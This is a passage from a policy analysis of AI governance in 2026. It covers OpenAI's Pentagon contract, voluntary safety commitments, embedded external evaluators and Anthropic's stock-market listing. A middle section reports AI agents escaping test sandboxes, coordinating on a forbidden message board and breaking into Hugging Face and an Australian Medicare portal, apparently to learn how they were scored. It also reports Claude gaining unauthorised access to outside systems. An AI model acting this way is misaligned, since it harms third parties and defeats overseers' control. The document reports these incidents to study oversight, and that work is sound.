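Outsiders cannot enforce any of these terms. OpenAI says its cloud setup lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the red lines, but that makes the supplier the only inspector of its own customer, and the work is classified. OpenAI names no outside body that would check either side or publish findings. The only remedy it mentions is terminating the contract, which it does not expect to do. The users who pressed for these changes have no rights under the contract, unlike the unions in the Bangladesh Accord, which had a right to arbitration.

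### The school in Minab

The amended terms add protections for Americans but none for people in other countries, whom the Pentagon is far more likely to target. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the biggest losers were "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones", and warned that secrecy would make the effects of military AI hard to study.

On 28 February, the day OpenAI published its terms, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American military used Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

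The cause is in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026, describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

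If a human approved the strike, Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented it. Bombing the school was not domestic surveillance, and a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves its target. Amodei also said in his February statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The company could therefore keep every promise that had won it new users while its model helped choose targets in Iran.

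The app figures show no sign of users leaving Claude as they had left ChatGPT. Claude's share of American daily users rose in March and again in April. This fits the earlier finding that misconduct far from home does little damage to an American company's reputation, but the comparison is loose. Claude's role is unproven, many users may not have heard about it that spring, and those who had might still have preferred the company that resisted the Pentagon. Palantir sells to governments and businesses and had no popular app that people could delete.

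### The state as customer and punisher

If 2.5 million people had each cancelled a $20 plan for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, three times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract. Consumers could therefore, in principle, put more revenue at stake than the military. But the government can also exclude a company from other business, as it did when the label barred Claude from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Mato Grosso had similarly used its tax law against traders that took part in the soy moratorium. A punishment for keeping a safety rule adds to C, the cost of compliance, in the inequality p(S + R) > C.

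Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

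That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's main safeguard is its full control over the filters around its models, and a suspicious Pentagon could describe those filters the same way. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

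The punishment did not ruin Anthropic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at almost $17 billion, well above OpenAI's, although the two companies count sales differently. Most of that growth probably came from business customers who wanted Claude for coding, so it is weak evidence of whether the public rewards a refusal. A developer without such customers would have found the label much harder to survive. OpenAI has also seen what can follow a break with the Pentagon, which makes it less likely to cancel its contract, the one remedy it has stated.

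## AI developers' safety promises and the agent break-ins of 2026

OpenAI can cancel its contract if the Pentagon breaks the agreed terms, but the public has no contract with OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer about how it tests, secures and releases its models. The public has only the promises these companies have made since 2023, to governments and in their own policies. In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' computers. The companies then promised to give outside evaluators access.

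### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The other four commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-made images and sound, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

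At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. The Seoul promise was more precise than the White House ones, but each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether it had exceeded that limit.

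Like the early Responsible Care code, both sets of commitments lacked penalties. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, from the rules for sentencing software in American courts to the EU's AI Act, and judged the developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

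### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. For example, a company passed the question on "trust and safety teams" if it had published a document naming such a team and showing that the team had resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

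| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73–83% | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%) |
| 50–67% | Amazon and Meta (67%), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50%) |
| 37–43% | Cohere (43%), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37%) |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53%, but scores varied widely by topic. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because half of them made no such models and passed by default. The eight that did averaged 84%. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9% for model weights, but that is impossible with 11 zeros and no full marks. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share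 non-public information with the government.

The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company got no credit for promises it kept without publishing evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, since describing the defences in detail may help someone steal them. The scores therefore measure openness better than conduct. The study also had no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

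The scores do not track public exposure either. Apple came last even though its brand is far better known than Anthropic's. Part of the gap is explained by Apple having signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, but they are among the largest developers and had more to publish.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

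Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained the most demanding safety promise of any developer. If Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it removed this unilateral commitment, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

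The argument has some force. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. Critics reply that Anthropic helps create the race it describes. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organized a statement accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

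The change also shows how easily Anthropic could abandon its original promise. It had written the policy itself and could rewrite it, and no outsider had the right to object. Its reputation for caution did not protect the promise either. At the end of that month, users flocked to Claude because of Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon. A widely reported refusal can win customers, but few of them will read a revised safety policy.

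### Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize a September brief on the episode by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated when they were supposed to work separately, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

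METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The other break-in is a clearer case of distant harm. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Under the Bangladesh Accord, a safety inspector's report had to reach the factory's workers within two weeks. Australians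 had no such right and depended on a company across the Pacific to tell them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems in three cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four tests, an outside partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, found no further cases of similar severity, and said it had notified everyone affected.

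By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These disclosures gave the public far more information than it had before, but the companies chose what to look for and when to report it, so they had a large influence over p, the chance that a breach comes to light.

### The pledges of September 2026

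Outside evaluators had often examined only the finished model, shortly before release, and such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the danger arose much earlier, while OpenAI was still developing its models. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued that outsiders would need the same access as employees.

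By then the two leading developers had publicly promised access to outside evaluators. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its training methods. On 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work, though neither remark committed a company to anything.

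Microsoft AI followed on 14 September with a draft code of conduct, open to public comment for six weeks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the draft forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their task without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. These are sensible aims for training a model. But they are rules for the model's behaviour, and as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, they leave open who at the company has the power to shut a model down and who is accountable if that power isn't used.

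### What moved the companies

The timing suggests that the public reaction to the break-ins was not the main reason for Anthropic's pledge. METR staff had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, a month before the pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Before any of the break-ins became public, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had described a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pledge turned an arrangement already under way into a public and lasting promise.

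Alarm inside the company seems to have mattered more. Days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there and stayed, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Doubts among such researchers are also a form of reputational pressure, and a chief executive hears about them sooner than about a customer's complaint.

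Reputation better explains OpenAI's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pledge came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the AI field and Anthropic had made the same promise. With its own agents in the news, OpenAI could hardly offer less than its rival. But there is no sign that it was losing customers, and its revenue grew strongly in the months when the attack became public. The Medicare breach could have played little part, because the Australian government itself learned of it only in the month of the pledge.

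Companies also had to consider governments. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI later presented its evaluator programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. The most plausible reading is that rivalry and embarrassment produced Altman's pledge, but OpenAI used its commitment to the government as the standard for what it delivered.

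### What METR saw at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's employee-like access had begun. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information.

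METR conducted its review of 20 October under an older and more restrictive arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. The review covered misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. That was an increase from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

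Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. That main reason will stop applying as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

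In its longer assessment, published on 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

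Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than the secret audit reports on Rana Plaza's factories, which gave buyers no hint of what was missing. But the stricter redactions came under the more generous terms, so the right to publish helps less when the most useful evidence is also the most commercially sensitive.

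METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. NPR reports that METR's findings on the speed of research prompted calls for new regulation. The evaluators may therefore have more influence through legislators than through customers.

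### OpenAI's dismissals and its assessors

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

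Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer does have secrets that employees must keep, even from an evaluator, and an employee may well have broken a rule about them. But whatever the reason for it, the case may make other employees less willing to talk to embedded evaluators, who depend on that willingness.

Five weeks later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named the four organizations it would admit:

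- Apollo Research sends six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a research non-profit, spends six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test the systems that monitor models.
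- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

According to passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, the assessors may see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two appear to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

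Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

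This is a good safeguard against a quietly edited report. It does less for an employee with bad news, who must either go through the company or hope that Apollo can prove the point another way. OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may happen, but so far the programme falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

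By early December 2026, embedded evaluation had produced published findings at Anthropic but was only beginning at OpenAI. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on 13 November, so the pilot was unlikely to finish before late December, and Apollo's four-month engagement runs into March 2027.

### Who pays, and who can stop a model

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR says it is funded by donations. The consulting company Accenture is also evaluating Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The dam certificate at Brumadinho and the Gujarat audit experiment both support that view.

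Goodfire's position is also awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's than an assessor's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, even though METR takes no fee. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that professional rules would bar accountants with such ties from the audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it is not too close to Anthropic to be honest, but they don't answer the last point, because Anthropic could end METR's access after any of them.

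Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold but could not make Anthropic act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Evaluators can also check only the promises a company still makes. By the time Anthropic invited METR to verify its commitments, it had dropped the one that would have required it to pause unilaterally.

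In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions, but a court can give them weight. On 16 November, the day OpenAI named its assessors, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, the penalty S will no longer be zero for a developer that neglects its safeguards. The suit could also make companies more cautious about what they disclose, because any incident they publish may become evidence against them.

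## Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, three days after California sued OpenAI, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, gives investors unusual leverage because the company wants to raise a lot of money by a particular date and must first publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Investors who wanted firmer safety promises from a frontier developer were unlikely to get a better chance to ask for them.

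### Requests to postpone the listing

Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Dario Amodei asking the company to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

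金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) reports that Levine, who oversees pension funds managing $330 billion for more than 750,000 people, warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could lower the share price. But the city's existing stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. That is at most about 0.003% of the money Levine oversees, so the city had almost nothing to withdraw and could only decline to buy more.

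SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also published a letter urging caution. Just before the shares went on sale, officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to explain how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with going public (东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026)).

Anthropic went ahead and published its prospectus ten days after Levine's request became public. The request was easy to turn down because it asked Anthropic to solve problems that no developer yet knows how to solve. By contrast, the pension funds that won a standard for mine-waste dams had asked for information that a company could hand over in 45 days.

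### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on Wednesday 18 November, the day before trading began. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

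The signers include both campaigners for a pause in AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They also include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

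Anthropic's prospectus supports the charge about self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The charge about weakened pledges is partly fair. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause alone, but the signers' claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, because the company gave its reasons.

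The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In October somebody leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

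The statement had two weaknesses as a way to influence investors. Large investors normally place their orders before a company sets its final price, so most had probably decided by that Wednesday. The signers also made no specific request, so even investors who agreed with them would not have learned what Anthropic had to do to deserve their money.

Amodei addressed the critics at the Nasdaq ceremony the next day. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models for as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. A spokesperson later told Fortune that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to that vision.

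*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

### What investors paid

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, selling shares at $83, and another $26 billion in a private sale. Trading opened above $111 a share, but the price soon settled at around $97 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). On the second day it was about $86 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On 24 November it fell below the offer price for the first time, touching $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi,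 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

Nolan puts Anthropic's total value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day, while Tangermann puts it at over $1.3 trillion when the shares traded at around $97. Tangermann's figure implies roughly 13 billion shares. With that many shares, a value of $1.76 trillion would require a price of about $130, which the shares never reached. Nolan's figure probably includes shares that employees have yet to receive. Both figures are below the $2 trillion that Anthropic had hoped for.

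### Why the price does not settle the question

Neither the $81.3 billion nor the later fall shows whether investors cared about safety, because other news was moving the price. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reports that investors widely treated Anthropic's shares as a bet on the whole AI industry. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before, and opponents of data centres had just won seats in Congress. The cause of the fall on 24 November was unclear even that day, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). In *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, Dina (2026) reports that one analyst called it "the real price discovery", which would mean that the first buyers had paid too much.

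We also cannot observe how much Anthropic would have raised with a stronger or weaker safety record.

Investors may also have been willing to pay less because of the danger. If investors who want an 8% return also see a 1% chance each year that an accident will destroy a company with steady profits, they will pay about 11% less for it. Anthropic's shares lost more than that in their first hours of trading, so a discount of this size could exist without anyone being able to detect it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less because the company has legal duties beyond profit.

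Such a discount would reflect only the risk to the company itself. If a criminal used Claude to shut down a foreign hospital and Anthropic's sales did not fall, a buyer who cared only about money would have no reason to pay less for the shares. So investors' attention to risk is a poor guide to whether they would punish distant harm.

Better evidence would come from comparing developers after specific news, as the study of killings around mines did with mining companies. Anthropic now has a daily share price, so researchers could compare its movements with those of other AI shares when an evaluator publishes a critical review or Anthropic drops a safeguard. It would also help to know which large funds refused to buy and why, and whether any fund obtained a promise in exchange for its order.

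### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic warned share buyers that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were careless, and that its own safeguards might prove inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks it still played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling models as routine.

Anthropic also presented its safety views as a financial risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned of possible investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company said it expected to keep speaking out anyway. Its disputes with Washington included the Pentagon's supply chain label, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls.

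Anthropic describes a process for releasing models but not a fixed rule, and Sharma (2026) summarises the process in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. A specialist team examines each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company decides case by case whether to delay its release, restrict access or withhold it. Under a separate policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. The company needs approval from both its board and its trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose much the same danger.

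How much Anthropic would spend on safety is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the company's willingness to bear real costs. Sharma, who sits on international AI standards committees, suggests a practical test in which a board asks its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch.

Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model. By Mowshowitz's figures, its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, about $5 billion more than in the previous quarter. If a delay cost a similar amount, the company could cover it from the $131 billion it had on hand even before the listing. Its bigger problem is that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps growing.

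Some investors' contracts already include growth terms. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Missing a revenue target could therefore have agreed financial consequences, but the release process that Sharma describes has no equivalent for a missed safety test.

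### Who can stop Anthropic dropping a safety practice

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

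The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect and remove four of the seven directors through a special class of shares, although one of those seats needs additional approvals. The seven co-founders hold a single share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Ordinary buyers get one vote per share. Business partners such as Google mostly hold shares without votes.

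The table shows what each group could do if Anthropic abandoned a safety practice.

| Group | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Vote, speak or sell | Together they have at most 49.9% of the votes |
| Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares | Sue the directors for failing to balance the three interests | Courts give directors wide discretion |
| Outside investors with 10% of eligible votes for a year | Sue to enforce the trust agreement | The agreement covers the Trust's powers, not safety tests |
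| The Trust | Replace the directors it elects | Founders and shareholders can dissolve it |
| The founders | Outvote all other shareholders | They cannot elect the board majority |
| People harmed by a model | Bring an ordinary lawsuit | The directors owe them no public benefit duty |

The second row and the last come from Delaware's corporation law, under which Anthropic is incorporated. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so any pension fund could sue. Winning would be difficult, because a director with no conflict of interest who makes an informed decision generally meets the duty unless no person of sound judgment would have agreed with the decision. Anthropic could argue, as it did in February, that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, and a judge would probably find that reasonable.

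Enforcing the trust agreement requires far more money. Sharma points out that investors must hold 10% of the eligible votes for the year before the lawsuit and throughout it. In a company worth about $1 trillion, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars.

Independently of the Trust, American securities law also lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus, such as a description of a safeguard that Anthropic did not have. They could not sue on that basis merely because the company later dropped a real safeguard and told them so.

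### Whether the structure protects safety

Anthropic argues that investors cannot force it to release a model early. A hedge fund that bought shares and demanded a faster launch could not outvote the founders or replace the directors the Trust chose. The directors could also accept lower profits without breaking their duty to shareholders. Dissolving the Trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so any one founder could block it.

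Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that this would hold in a serious dispute. He told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay a powerful model, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against them and neutralize their control. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus similarly and thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Experts cited in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) add that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

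The listing gave the people in that possible alliance more to lose. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Tallarita expects the share price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, and expects that to put pressure on the company. But wealth can also make staff more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, worth more than $4 million for the average employee. A researcher with that much money can afford to resign in protest, as Coxon did, although the unsold 90% is a reason to stay quiet.

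The structure blocks investor pressure both for and against safety measures. The votes that would defeat a hedge fund would also defeat Levine if New York's pension funds asked for an outside auditor with the power to halt a release. The Church of England Pensions Board met the same obstacle at mining companies with a controlling shareholder. Whether Anthropic keeps a costly safety practice therefore depends mainly on the founders and trustees. Investors can do little except sell their shares, which will hurt the company only if it needs to issue more.

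### Shareholders of the other developers

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the kind of control Anthropic's founders have to arrangements at other companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, and at Alphabet, Google's parent, the two founders do. Outside shareholders can put a proposal on AI to the annual meeting of either company, but they cannot pass it without the founders' votes. No founder controls Microsoft or Amazon, so a large vote against their managers would be more embarrassing. Even there, shareholder proposals are usually advisory, and the board may ignore one that passes.

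OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. It filed preliminary listing papers in June, shortly after Anthropic, but Sam Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. Investors who regret buying Anthropic's shares without conditions could still ask OpenAI for a binding promise before it lists.

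## What separated binding regimes from cosmetic codes

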